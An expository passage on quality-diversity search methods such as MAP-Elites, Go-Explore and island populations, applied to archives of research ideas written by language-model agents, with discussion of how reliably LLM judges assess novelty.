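The robot that raised the short, medium cell from 2 to 4 was a grandchild of the slowest robot in the grid. A search that copied only the fastest robot would have discarded that grandparent at the start. The grid kept it as a stepping stone to better robots, and competition inside each cell favored faster ones.

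On a grid, coverage is the share of fillable cells that the search has filled. In the example, it rises from 3/6 to 5/6 if all six cells can be filled. If physics rules out a tall, light robot, the final coverage is 5/5, but a researcher may not know whether an empty cell is impossible or just hard to reach. For a related measure of quality across the grid, Mouret and Clune left out any cell that no run of any algorithm had filled. This avoids penalising a search for leaving impossible cells empty, but the measure cannot reveal a region that every method missed.

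Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, measured variety and quality together with the QD-score:

QD-score = sum over all cells of the best performance found in that cell

An empty cell adds zero. The score in the example rises from 8 to 15. Three cells with speeds of 5 would also total 15, so the QD-score is most informative alongside coverage. Both numbers depend on where the user sets the boundaries between cells, and Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) proposed alternatives that need no grid.

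Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that had to recognise patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel "retina". The grid's traits were a network's connection cost and its modularity, meaning how far it divides into separate parts. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites had higher coverage than random sampling, an ordinary evolutionary search and novelty search with local competition. It also found better networks, both overall and cell by cell. It was surprising that MAP-Elites beat the ordinary search on the single best network, because the ordinary search was designed only to find that network. Mouret and Clune described these results as preliminary and planned to redo the experiments.

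Random sampling had the second-highest coverage, after MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune suggest that it fell behind because most random networks may land near the middle of the grid, which would make one in a corner very unlikely. MAP-Elites can fill a cell slightly closer to the corner, copy the network in that cell and continue from there. Mouret and Clune also traced the ancestors of four of the best networks and found that the family lines often passed through many regions of the grid.

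### When the grid measures the wrong thing

Users often want variety in a trait that has little to do with success. Pugh and colleagues tested this case in mazes with several routes to the goal, comparing two descriptors. One was the robot's end position. The other was the direction the robot mostly faced (north, east, south or west) during each fifth of its run. This gives 4^5, or 1,024, possible patterns, and a robot can produce any of them without leaving the first dead end.

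In the easiest maze, one MAP-Elites run filled all 1,024 cells but had a QD-score of only about 421,000 out of a possible 1,024,000, because many of its robots only drove around inside the main trap. Most other MAP-Elites runs scored above 950,000. In the two harder mazes, every method that sought variety in end position made more progress than an ordinary goal-directed search, while every method that sought variety only in facing direction made less. In the hardest maze, methods that sought new end positions also collected a better set of patterns of facing direction than methods that sought those patterns directly.

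Pugh and colleagues therefore recommend using two descriptors, one for the variety the user wants and another that helps the search escape dead ends. One such combination was among the best methods on all three mazes. For research proposals, varying the dataset or the field of application might be like varying the direction a robot faces, in that it could fill a grid without bringing any proposal closer to working.

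The candidates in a full grid can also work in similar ways. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that the best candidates are likely to come from a small part of the design space, because high performers have a lot in common. Their behaviour can still differ widely, since small changes in a design can have large effects.

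### Go-Explore and islands

Go-Explore applies an archive of cells to tasks that require long sequences of actions, such as video games. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues argue in *First return, then explore* (2020) that earlier methods failed at such tasks because they lost track of promising places and because the random actions they took on the way stopped them from getting back. Go-Explore stores the best route it has found to each cell. It picks a cell, returns there by restoring a saved state of the game, and only then takes random actions, adding any new cells it reaches. Unlike MAP-Elites, which would alter a whole strategy and run it again from the start, Go-Explore extends a route from where it ended.

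In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Go-Explore scored 43,791 using shrunken screen images as cells, compared with 11,618 for the previous best method. With hand-designed cells based on the character's room, position, level and keys, it scored 1,731,645. Some of that gain came from using the positions to favour cells with unvisited neighbours, but the difference again shows how much can depend on the descriptor. A research agent can return to an earlier point much as Go-Explore does, by reloading saved code and notes, unless an experiment has used up a physical sample.

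Island populations preserve variety without a descriptor. The program divides the candidates into groups, called islands, that evolve separately, and occasionally copies a few good candidates from one island to another. A strong early candidate can take over its own island, but it cannot displace candidates on other islands until it migrates. Frequent migration makes the islands behave like a single population, while rare migration slows the spread of improvements. Two islands can still arrive at the same design, because they differ only through chance and history. This is more likely if one language model generates the candidates on every island, since each island then receives the ideas that the model produces most often.

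### Where a shared model can enter

In most of these experiments, random changes produced new candidates, people chose the descriptors, and a simulator measured what each candidate did. A language model can do any of these jobs. AlphaEvolve, Google's language-model system for mathematical discovery, already includes MAP-Elites, according to *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a page from LORIA, the French laboratory where Mouret works.

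Replacing random mutation with a language model's rewrites lets the search work with far fewer tests. Random changes to the text of a research proposal would almost always produce nonsense, whereas a model's rewrites usually make sense. The maze runs used up to 250,000 tests each, which would be impractical if each test were a research experiment. However, a language model's rewrites are biased toward popular ideas, unlike random mutations. Even if most rewrites turn an unusual proposal back into a common one, the archive still holds the unusual original, so the search can try again. An archive can therefore compensate for the model's bias through extra attempts, but it can't help if the model never writes the change that the search needs.

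A model can also choose the descriptors or sort proposals into cells. People then don't have to foresee every useful trait, and the model can label thousands of proposals. However, the search preserves only the differences that the model detects. If two proposals differ in a way it doesn't detect, they compete for one cell and the search discards one of them, much as the closeness descriptor hid robots on the right route. Embeddings can cause the opposite problem by treating new wording as a new idea. The search then rewards rewording, just as it can reward robots for wandering outside the maze. A model that lists the possible directions may also omit those it would never propose, and coverage can reach 100% without them because they have no cells.

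The simulator recorded where a robot stopped, but a model judging a research proposal can only predict how well it would work, and MAP-Elites tends to keep the predictions that are too high. Suppose 20 equally good proposals land in one cell and the judge's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. MAP-Elites keeps the proposal with the highest score, which on average is about 0.9 points too high. A better proposal with an accurate score may then fail to replace it. Scoring the kept proposal again would correct random errors, but not a consistent preference for familiar ideas. If the same model also writes the proposals, that preference can make an unusual proposal rare and also give it a score too low to keep its cell. Agents that improve a program can run it instead of relying on a judge, but many research proposals have no such quick test.

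## Building an archive of research ideas

A MAP-Elites archive of robots needs little more than a grid and a speed for each robot. Research proposals are harder to archive because they are texts, and nobody has yet carried out most of them. The archive's designer must decide what to store, which differences count, how much of the archive to show the generator (the model that writes new proposals), and when to admit a new idea. Some systems give this work to an agent. The idea manager in *AIM* (2026), for example, has separate operations for organising, estimating, expanding and dispatching ideas.

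### What to store

The archive should include finished proposals because new ones build on them and have to differ from them. It should also keep rejected proposals, since the model may well propose them again. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that invents training tasks for a simulated robot. Its archive includes tasks the robot failed to learn, which help the generator avoid tasks that are still too hard. An archive of research ideas should also record why each one failed, so that ideas rejected for missing equipment can be reconsidered if it becomes available, while duplicates stay excluded.

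A third kind of entry is the ancestor, an earlier version from which a proposal developed. If the archive doesn't keep ancestors, a series of revisions can return to a version that the system has already abandoned. Keeping them also lets the system detect when ten proposals all descend from the same one. *Ideas Have Genomes* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes human research in similar terms, with ideas inheriting mechanisms from earlier work, repairing its limitations and recombining its parts.

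Splitting every proposal into the same parts makes proposals easier to compare and recombine. *EvoGens* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) divides each proposal into a title, motivation, description, method and rationale.

### Which differences to count

A grid of problems by methods is the easiest descriptor to read. Each empty cell is a direction a coordinator can ask the generator to explore. The grid would also show the pattern Tang and Yang found, in which agents changed the method far more often than the research question, because their ideas would fill a single row for one problem. The drawback is size, since twenty problems and twenty methods make 400 cells, and adding five kinds of data makes 2,000, more than most laboratories could fill with serious proposals.

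Embeddings can be used to organize an archive without a list of problems or methods. A program can sort the vectors into clusters of similar ideas and keep the best idea in each. But clusters form only where ideas already exist, so the archive has no empty clusters to show which kinds of ideas are missing.

Another option is the part-by-part comparison in *IdeaTaste*, whose judge gives more weight to unusual matches:

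weight of a part = − log₂ p

Here p is the share of human papers that match at least one of their five nearest neighbours on that part. Suppose half of all papers share a type of contribution with a neighbour, while one in 16 shares a research plan. The weights are then 1 and 4. If these were the only parts, two proposals with the same type of contribution but different plans would have a similarity of 1/5, and two with the same plan but different types would have a similarity of 4/5. The weighting avoids treating proposals as alike merely because both introduce a new method, as most do.

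### Showing the archive and admitting ideas

The simplest way to use an archive is to list its titles in the prompt and forbid repeats. In *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations*, Farmer (2026) compared this with two alternatives by having one model write 1,000 recipes under each method. Repeating the same request scored 13.1% on a measure of coverage, and listing all earlier titles scored 35.1%. Asking for 100 themes in a single request and then for ten recipes on each theme scored 47.0%. The first figure is probably low because Farmer had turned off random sampling. The results suggest that a model can produce more variety by listing themes first than by adding one item at a time to a growing list, though this may not carry over from recipes to research.

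Faldor and colleagues give the generator only a small part of the archive. Their system picks a stored task at random, retrieves the tasks most similar to it, and prompts the generator for a new task that builds on them. A separate request then compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the whole archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different. The small selection gives the generator a specific starting point, and the later check catches repeats of tasks outside that selection.

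An archive with a grid can admit ideas by the MAP-Elites rule. Ogawa and Mori (2026), in *T-GADE*, do without cells and choose a whole population at once, aiming for the lowest value of

average error − T × diversity

where T sets how much diversity is worth. At T = 0 only quality counts, and if the rules allow copies, the population becomes copies of its best member. Ogawa and Mori tested the method on programs that pack items into bins, and measured diversity by where each program placed 5,000 items. A program with different code but the same placements therefore added nothing. At intermediate values of T, more than half of the improvements they traced descended from programs that were not the best in their population, which supports the case for keeping stepping stones. Quality gained little, however. The best value of T was zero in one version of the method and 0.001 in the other.

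### Two rounds of a small archive

Suppose research agents are looking for ways to reduce honeybee losses. Their grid crosses three problems (parasites, pesticides and lack of food) with three methods (hive sensors, field trials and breeding), giving nine cells. A model assigns each proposal to a cell and scores it out of 10, and the archive follows the MAP-Elites rule of keeping the highest-scoring proposal in each cell.

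| Round | Proposal | Cell | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A: detect mites from hive sounds | Parasites, sensors | 7 | Store |
| Start | B: compare colonies near sprayed and unsprayed fields | Pesticides, field trials | 6 | Store |
| Start | C: breed bees that clear mites from the nest | Parasites, breeding | 5 | Store |
| 1 | D: recognise mites by their acoustic signature | Parasites, sensors | 7 | Reject: no better than A |
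| 1 | E: weigh hives daily to spot food shortages | Food, sensors | 6 | Admit: empty cell |
| 1 | F: breed mite-clearing bees, using DNA tests to choose parents | Parasites, breeding | 7 | Admit: replaces C |
| 2 | G: combine hive weight and sound to detect pesticide poisoning | Pesticides, sensors | 6 | Admit: empty cell |
| 2 | H: test on 20 farms whether hive weight reveals food shortages | Food, field trials | 6 | Admit: empty cell |
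| 2 | I: move hives between farms less often | Parasites, field trials | 5 | Admit: empty cell |

In round 1, the prompt contains A, B and C and a request for something different. D just rewords A, so the archive records it as rejected, and the next prompt can include a warning against it. The archive also moves C to the list of ancestors. In round 2, the prompt also lists the empty cells. The generator could combine the sensors from A and E to produce G because the prompt included both. Seven of the nine cells are now full.

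The archive also contains two mistakes. H is nearly the same project as E, but the model put it in a different cell because it mentions farms. Proposal I concerns diseases that spread when beekeepers truck hives around the country. The grid has no row for disease and no column for changing how beekeepers work, so the model chose the nearest cell. If a routine trial of a mite treatment scores 6 in round 3, it will replace proposal I. The archive will then lose its only proposal about transport, but its coverage will still be seven out of nine.

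### How models came to judge variety

Researchers began to use language models for such judgements in 2023. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argued in *OMNI* that a search will exploit any simple formula for novelty. For example, a household robot could keep scoring well forever by rearranging the cutlery. They replaced the formula with a "model of interestingness", a language model that is given the tasks an agent has mastered and predicts which others people would find interesting. The system multiplies the selection weight of every task the model labels boring by 0.001.

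They tested the filter in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*. The task list contained 15 useful tasks, 90 repetitive ones such as collecting several pieces of wood, and 1,023 that were too hard to learn. With the filter, the agent learned 14 of the useful tasks. It learned nine when the system chose tasks only by how quickly the agent was improving at them, and three when it chose at random. The filter also helped when the uninteresting tasks were reworded duplicates, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". These duplicates are easy to recognise, but it is often much harder to tell whether one research proposal is a minor variation on another.

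*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) used a language model for every part of MAP-Elites. The model wrote new texts from stored examples, placed them in a grid and judged their quality. To place a story on a scale from happy to tragic endings, for instance, the program asked the model which kind of ending the story had and used the probabilities of the two answers to set its position. For 280 human labels, the model agreed with a person 73% of the time, as often as two people agreed with each other. When both people chose the same label, other than "neutral", the model matched them 95% of the time.

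The method beat every alternative on the model's own scores for opinion pieces and short stories. The difference was much smaller in human ratings, which gave its texts a combined score for quality and variety of 0.772, compared with 0.767 for texts generated from one fixed prompt without search. The raters were team members and colleagues who did not know which method had produced which text, but they read only five texts from each run.

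A test with poems, sorted into a grid of five genres and five tones, shows more clearly where the variety came from. Having GPT-4 repeatedly rewrite stored poems, with an instruction to change both genre and tone, scored 130 out of a possible 250. Writing 200 unrelated poems scored 76, and rewriting the same starting poem 200 times scored 99, so building on earlier results helped. Some cells still stayed empty, including limericks, which GPT-4 can easily write. Naming a genre and tone in each request fixed this. After that change, asking for poems directly, with no archive, scored about as well as rewriting stored ones, although the archive still helped an older version of GPT-4. Most of the extra coverage therefore seems to come from naming the cells, which requires someone to know the genres and tones beforehand.

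Lim, Flageat and Cully (2024), in *Large Language Models as In-context AI Generators for Quality-Diversity*, turned that lesson into a general prompt. The prompt lists a sample of the archive, one candidate per line, with each candidate's score, traits and contents. The last line gives only a target score and target traits, and the model completes the contents. The target traits come from empty cells first, and the target score is about 20% above the best score shown. The examples can be ordered from least to most similar to the target. For the bees, the last line might specify a pesticide proposal that uses breeding and scores 8.

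In most tests, this method did better than MAP-Elites with random mutations, especially at finding high scores. The tests involved mathematical functions, a robot arm and a six-legged robot, and a program calculated the true score in each case. A research proposal's score comes from a judge instead, so asking for a higher score may just produce text that pleases the judge.

### IDEAgent and EvoGens

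Two systems from 2026 apply these methods to research ideas. *IDEAgent* (2026) develops ideas in lineages and uses feedback on several criteria to repair weak ideas instead of discarding them. To keep the lineages distinct, it compares each idea with finished ideas, their ancestors and rejected proposals, and carries a short memory from one idea to the next.

*IDEAgent* also introduces a metric called Yield, the size of the largest set of ideas that all pass a quality threshold and all differ from one another:

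Yield = the most ideas one can choose such that every idea scores at least q and no two are too similar

With a threshold of 6, the bee archive has a Yield of 5, because proposal I fails the threshold and E and H are too similar to count separately. Searching for the largest set of distinct proposals matters when similarities overlap. If X resembles both Y and Z, but Y and Z differ, a program that picked X first would count one idea instead of two. Repeating the best idea can raise a population's average score, and adding nonsense can raise its diversity score, but neither raises its Yield.

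Across 32 computer-science topics, *IDEAgent* had 3.89 times the Yield of the best competing system and produced at least one qualifying idea on eight times as many topics. The competing system therefore had a qualifying idea on at most four topics, so much of the gain may come from getting any idea over the threshold. Repair could do that without making the ideas more varied, and the paper credits repair and refinement with making ideas clearer and more rigorous. Counting distinct ideas before applying the threshold would show how much the comparisons with earlier ideas added.

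EvoGens uses embeddings to maintain variety. It starts from one published paper and ten of its references, and GPT-4o-mini writes an initial population. A second model, GPT-5-mini, scores every idea on six criteria. In each of three rounds, the system does the following:

1. It rewrites every idea using newly retrieved papers. High-ranked ideas get closely related papers, and the lowest-ranked get papers from distant fields.
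2. It clusters the ideas by their embeddings, takes the best from each cluster, and pairs dissimilar ones to combine into new ideas.
3. It clusters the new ideas and keeps the best in each cluster as the next population.

The old population does not carry over, so an idea survives only through its descendants. This prevents a strong early idea from blocking its successors, but a poor rewrite can permanently lose a good idea, which is the main risk an archive protects against.

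Li and colleagues tested EvoGens on 144 language-processing papers, measuring diversity as the share of ideas whose similarity to every other idea is below 0.8. EvoGens scored 0.55, the highest of the five systems, and the next best scored 0.42. The increase they report, from 0.24 to 0.55, is relative to AI Scientist. EvoGens tied for second on quality.

The measure is also hard to convert into a number of distinct ideas because it excludes both members of a similar pair, so ten ideas in five identical pairs would score zero. In a set of 40 ideas, a score of 0.55 means that 22 have no near-duplicate. The other 18 could be one idea written 18 times or nine ideas written twice, so the set contains between 23 and 31 distinct ideas. By the same reasoning, the system that scored 0.42 produced between 18 and 28, so it may have produced more distinct ideas than the higher-scoring system. Li and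 colleagues name only one embedding model, which EvoGens uses for clustering, so EvoGens was probably optimising the measure used to grade it.

Tests with parts of EvoGens removed help show where the gain came from. Diversity was still 0.49 without the ranking-based rewriting and the combination step, which left mainly the clustering and a uniform way of retrieving papers. Novelty, the share of ideas with a similarity below 0.4 to all the reference papers, fell from 0.40 to 0.06 when every idea received the same retrieval instructions. Novelty also did not grow over the three rounds (0.42, 0.38 and 0.40), while diversity rose from 0.35 to 0.55. The archive-like part of EvoGens seems to have spread the ideas out, while their distance from the reference papers depended on what the model read. No human experts assessed the ideas.

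### What a model-built archive misses

The bee grid had no row for disease because nobody thought of one, and a model that designs its own grid will tend to omit the directions it rarely proposes. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* requires the user to specify the traits. When the grid varied whether a spy or a politician was the hero, many stories neglected how the two characters dealt with each other, which was not a specified trait. The paper suggests asking a language model which traits people would care about. That would add traits the user had forgotten, but not ones the model is also unfamiliar with.

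Paraphrases such as H make an archive look fuller than it is, and comparing a new idea only with the idea already in its cell will miss them. Comparing H with the nearest ideas across the whole archive would have caught it, but would have taken one more request to the judge.

Switching from labels to embeddings is risky. When *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* used embeddings instead of a model's answers, both to label texts and to judge their quality, human ratings of the texts fell in all four versions of the search, for example from 3.2 to 1.7 out of 5. The highest-scoring texts resembled the sentence that defined the topic. People agreed with the embeddings' labels only slightly less often than with the model's, so the result is mainly evidence against using embeddings to judge quality.

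A model's judgment of what is interesting may be the hardest problem to notice, because it leaves no trace in the archive. Faldor and colleagues' system discards tasks that the model rates as dull before the robot tries them. In *OMNI*, a dull task has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected over one interesting task that is otherwise equal. This filtering is useful when the task is collecting a fourth piece of wood, but it would also suppress a research direction that the model rates as dull because little has been written about it. Zhang and colleagues did not train any part of their system to prevent this, because they aimed to reproduce people's sense of what is interesting, including whatever people overlook.

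Judges also become less reliable as a search raises scores. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, the model's quality scores generally matched human ratings, but not among texts that scored above 0.995 out of 1. The search had apparently found phrasing that the judge rated highly and people did not. The paper suggests using several models as judges, which helps only if they make different mistakes.

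The archive's descriptors could come from people instead of the model. Specialists would probably have included a category for bee diseases, but their categories will follow the existing divisions of their field, and a proposal that crosses those divisions may still not fit. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) infers descriptors from people's judgements about which candidates are similar, so nobody has to name them. This could capture differences that specialists recognise but would not think to list. But people can compare only the candidates they are shown, so their judgements provide no information about directions that nobody has proposed. Research proposals would also be expensive to label, because each comparison needs someone who understands both proposals.

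Another response is to combine descriptors that fail in different ways. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, reduce each text's embedding to two numbers and add features that a program can calculate directly, such as the length of a piece of code and whether it uses recursion. Their system covered 46.4% more of the grid than the 2023 method on programming and writing tasks, but it also changed how the model generated text, so the descriptors may account for only part of the gain. For research proposals, the equivalent features might be the dataset, the instrument or the quantity to be measured. Two proposals that use the same instrument to measure the same quantity in the same hives would then count as close, even if their wording was very different.

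A cell marked "other" is easy to add to any of these. It accepts proposals that fit no existing cell and holds several of them without making them compete. In the bee archive, it would have held proposal I until a person read it and added a row for disease.

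## Checking whether an idea is new

Whether an idea is new depends on the body of knowledge it is compared with. For a research agent, that can be its own archive, the published literature, or the knowledge in its model. A proposal to count the mites that fall onto a sticky board under the hive would be new to the bee archive, although beekeepers have used such boards for decades.

### New to what?

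An idea is new to the archive if it differs from everything the agents have stored, which is commonly tested with a threshold on embedding similarity. The agent in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* generated 4,000 ideas per topic and rejected any whose similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8, which left about 200. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch until the total levelled off. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, later ran the same method with 500 ideas per topic and kept 138, which suggests that the other 3,500 ideas in the first study added only about 60. The threshold probably exaggerates the plateau, because each new idea is compared with a longer list of earlier ones, and two different ideas can have a similarity above 0.8, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with metaphors.

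An idea is new to the literature if nobody has published it. This is hard to establish even in mathematics, where problems have exact statements. In October 2025, a public website listed 1,105 problems posed by Paul Erdős and marked 685 as open. But solutions are scattered across many sources, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), and mathematicians have wasted effort on problems that someone had already solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 81 results on Erdős problems that AI systems reached with little human help and with no earlier solution known at the time. People later found comparable earlier work for 24 of them (30%). One of the remaining results solves problem 728. A volunteer who had often traced earlier solutions found none for it, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges that a failed search cannot rule one out.

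An idea is new to the model if the model would hardly ever have produced it. One rough measure is perplexity, which is high when a text surprises the model:

perplexity = exp(− (1/n) × sum of ln p_i)

Here p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of n fragments, given the fragments before it. If every fragment has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) measures the perplexity of abstracts published after each model's knowledge cutoff. Replacing one word with a synonym changed the result by less than half a standard deviation. Rewriting the whole abstract would be a harder test, since a familiar idea in unfamiliar vocabulary could still have high perplexity. Counting how often the model proposes the idea unaided is a more direct check, but it takes many samples.

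An idea from a paper published last week may be new to the model but not to the literature. A model may also write the same unpublished idea in every other run. That idea could be valuable to science, but it adds nothing to the range of ideas the population covers, which depends on what is new to the model.

### When one model writes and judges

Only 38% of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined report any method for checking whether an idea is new. Some systems leave the check to the model that wrote the idea. In the method that Gupta and Pruthi reused, Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the proposals and decided whether they matched published papers.

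A model may propose a published idea because the paper was not in its training data or because the model does not recall it. If a program then uses the same model to check whether the idea is new, the model is likely to label it new for the same reason.

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, measured how web search changes novelty scores in Google's multi-agent system for generating hypotheses. They collected 200 ideas from bioRxiv papers that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, so all of them were already published. Without web search, the reviewing agent gave the ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 (95% confidence interval 5.93 to 6.34), which corresponds to "very likely novel". With search, the average was 2.38 (2.10 to 2.67), or "trivially modified".

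The higher score fairly described what was new to the model but was wrong about the literature. The test made searching look easier than it usually is. The search had no date limit, so the agent could find the paper an idea came from. Its scores for correctness also rose, from 7.40 to 8.46, as expected if it had read the results. None of the 200 ideas was new, so a judge that called every idea old would have done even better.

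Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o turn 480 published papers into proposals that disguised where the ideas came from, then tested how often two models detected the copying.

| Judge | Given the original paper | From memory | With literature search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 1.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 32.7% | 68.5% |

Both models could usually recognise a copy when they were given the original, so the main difficulty was finding the original. GPT-4o did better from memory, probably because it had written the copies. Using the same model to write and check proposals can therefore help when that model can recall the source. All 480 proposals were copies, so the test does not measure false alarms.

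A model may also favour ideas in its own style. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared models' research questions with 1,434 questions that human authors had pursued, drawn from 746 computer-science papers. Six models read the earlier work behind each human question and each wrote five questions of their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then judged the results. In 50 randomly chosen cases, two human experts also judged whether the human authors' question or the best of GPT-5.5's five was less obvious, without knowing which was which.

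| Evaluator | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

GPT-5.5 had an advantage with the model judges because it entered the best of five questions, chosen by those judges' scores. Even so, the experts and the models disagreed about which side was ahead. Simple self-preference doesn't explain the disagreement, because both judges ranked GPT-5.5's questions above those from their own model. A preference for polished model prose doesn't fully explain it either, because the authors' questions were also worded by a model, Gemini, which had reconstructed them from the papers.

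The experts found many of the generated questions narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. The Gemini judge may have given narrow questions higher originality scores. When a revised prompt led Gemini to write broader questions, the score fell from 2.39 to 1.90 out of 3. Embedding distance would have been no better at detecting the problem, because the authors' questions were closer to the background papers (average similarity 0.612) than any model's (0.550 to 0.602).

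### How well judges match experts

Models asked to judge novelty tend not to rate ideas as old. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, collected 1,381 ideas from submissions to a machine-learning conference and converted the reviewers' novelty ratings to a scale from 1 to 5. Seven models scored 277 of the ideas, with about 25 related abstracts supplied for each. Reviewers had rated 15 of these ideas "not novel", and no model identified any of them. GPT-5 and o3 had the smallest average error of the seven, 0.93 points, but always answering 3 would have given a smaller one, 0.86. The models' explanations nevertheless included most of the reviewers' reasons, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that the score is right. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, also tend to give middling scores.

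The largest comparison with experts is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rated hypotheses that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model judge's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any criterion. Standard formulas for novelty, including embedding distance and perplexity, did little better than chance at picking which of two ideas a scientist had rated more novel. Perplexity may still measure how new an idea is to the model, which the scientists were not rating.

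A judge's verdicts can also depend heavily on its instructions. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) paired conference papers that reviewers had praised for originality with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in a single attempt. One prompt told the judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Leaving out the sentence about reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. For each of those pairs, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, whether or not the labels are right.

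When judges rated ideas one at a time, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.9 out of 100 on a measure that weights novel and non-novel ideas equally, while the other five judges scored between 64.5 and 78.4. The choice of prompt also affected comparisons between idea generators, flipping a quarter to a third of verdicts on average. It moved the stronger generator's share of wins by up to 29 points, so a reported gain in novelty of that size could come from the judge's prompt.

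### A checking procedure

A coordinator can combine several checks that fail in different ways.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search the literature for each claim | Published work that the model has not seen or does not recall | Unindexed work, and work described in other terms |
| Compare mechanisms instead of wording | Renamed ideas, once a search has found the source | Sources that the search did not find |
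| Use a different judge | Gaps and preferences peculiar to the model that wrote the idea | Errors that most models share |
| Have experts check a sample | Renamed or unindexed work in their field | Copies outside the sample or the experts' knowledge |
| Repeat the search before starting work | Papers that appeared after the first check | Unpublished work under way elsewhere |

Searching for each claim separately can change the verdict on whether an idea is new. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) compares 26 pairs of research ideas, each with a human version and a model version. A judge that read only the texts preferred the human version on novelty by 19 to 3. A judge that extracted each novelty claim and searched earlier literature for it preferred the human version by only 13 to 9. The comparison does not establish which judge was right. The searching judge usefully records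 a claim with no match as unsupported rather than new. Databases omit many theses, internal reports and failed experiments, and a search can miss work described under another name. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) reports about 140 seemingly open questions that the literature had already answered and about 115 that it had answered by implication, and warns that more answers may exist in different terminology.

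Search results can lead a judge to reject novel ideas or accept routine ones. In one case that Sternlicht and colleagues examined, the judge read separate papers on two concepts and dismissed a combination of them that reviewers had considered novel. In another, it accepted a routine combination as novel because the retrieved papers did not contain it. More searching did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited searches scored 11 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much.

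The comparison should focus on mechanisms because the same method can appear under different names. One proposal from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* was to measure a language model's uncertainty using a "resonance graph". Gupta and Pruthi found that each part of the method matched a 2023 paper, which had called the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix". The original study's expert reviewers had missed the match. To catch such cases, a program can restate the proposal and each retrieved paper in plain terms, describing each method's input, what it does to that input, and its output.

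Results also depend on what the judge is asked. Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote ideas as a purpose and a mechanism, then asked whether they were novel. This did not make the verdicts more stable, and it lowered GPT-5.4's score by 8 points on the set with generated ideas. Gupta and Pruthi gave judges the narrower task of deciding whether a proposal copied a given paper, and the judges succeeded 89% of the time. Asking whether two mechanisms are the same is therefore safer than asking whether an idea is new.

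If two judges each miss 40% of copies, together they miss 16% when their errors are independent, but 40% when they miss the same ones. Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors. Sinhahajari and colleagues found that their Gemini and DeepSeek judges agreed with each other in 52% of cases and with the experts in only 22% to 40%. A judge trained on experts' ratings may differ more from the other judge. Bao and colleagues trained one that, in 69% of biology pairs, picked the idea a scientist considered more novel. However, the scientists gave lower novelty ratings to ideas that resembled their own, so the judge may partly have learned how far an idea was from one paper.

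Experts should look for a proposal's source instead of rating how original it seems. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written documents contained copied ideas and to find the originals. The experts found copying or heavy borrowing in 24% of the documents, counting only cases that the source papers' authors confirmed. The study had no human-written proposals for comparison, and telling the experts to assume copying may have encouraged false alarms. In four cases, the source papers' authors lowered the experts' similarity score by two or more points. But the documents with the closest matches had all passed automated checks.

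If experts find no copies in a random sample of n accepted proposals, the true share of copies could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. That limit is 14% for a sample of 20 and 3% for a sample of 100. Large samples take a lot of expert time. The expert who checked labels for Sternlicht and colleagues needed about five hours for 30 pairs. The sample should also include rejected proposals, because the novelty check may have wrongly rejected the only proposal in an unusual direction.

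Novelty labels in an archive become outdated as new papers appear. *IdeaTaste* uses a literature snapshot that ends in 2025, and it collected 5,188 papers on machine-learning systems alone from the first eight months of 2026. An idea that was new in December 2025 could have appeared in any of them. Labels that record whether an idea is new to the agents' model also need rechecking when that model is replaced.

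An idea can pass every novelty check because nobody thought it worth pursuing. In a blinded review for *IdeaTaste*, experts gave the worst ratings to the AI proposals whose ideas matched no 2026 human paper.

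## Choosing which proposals to pursue

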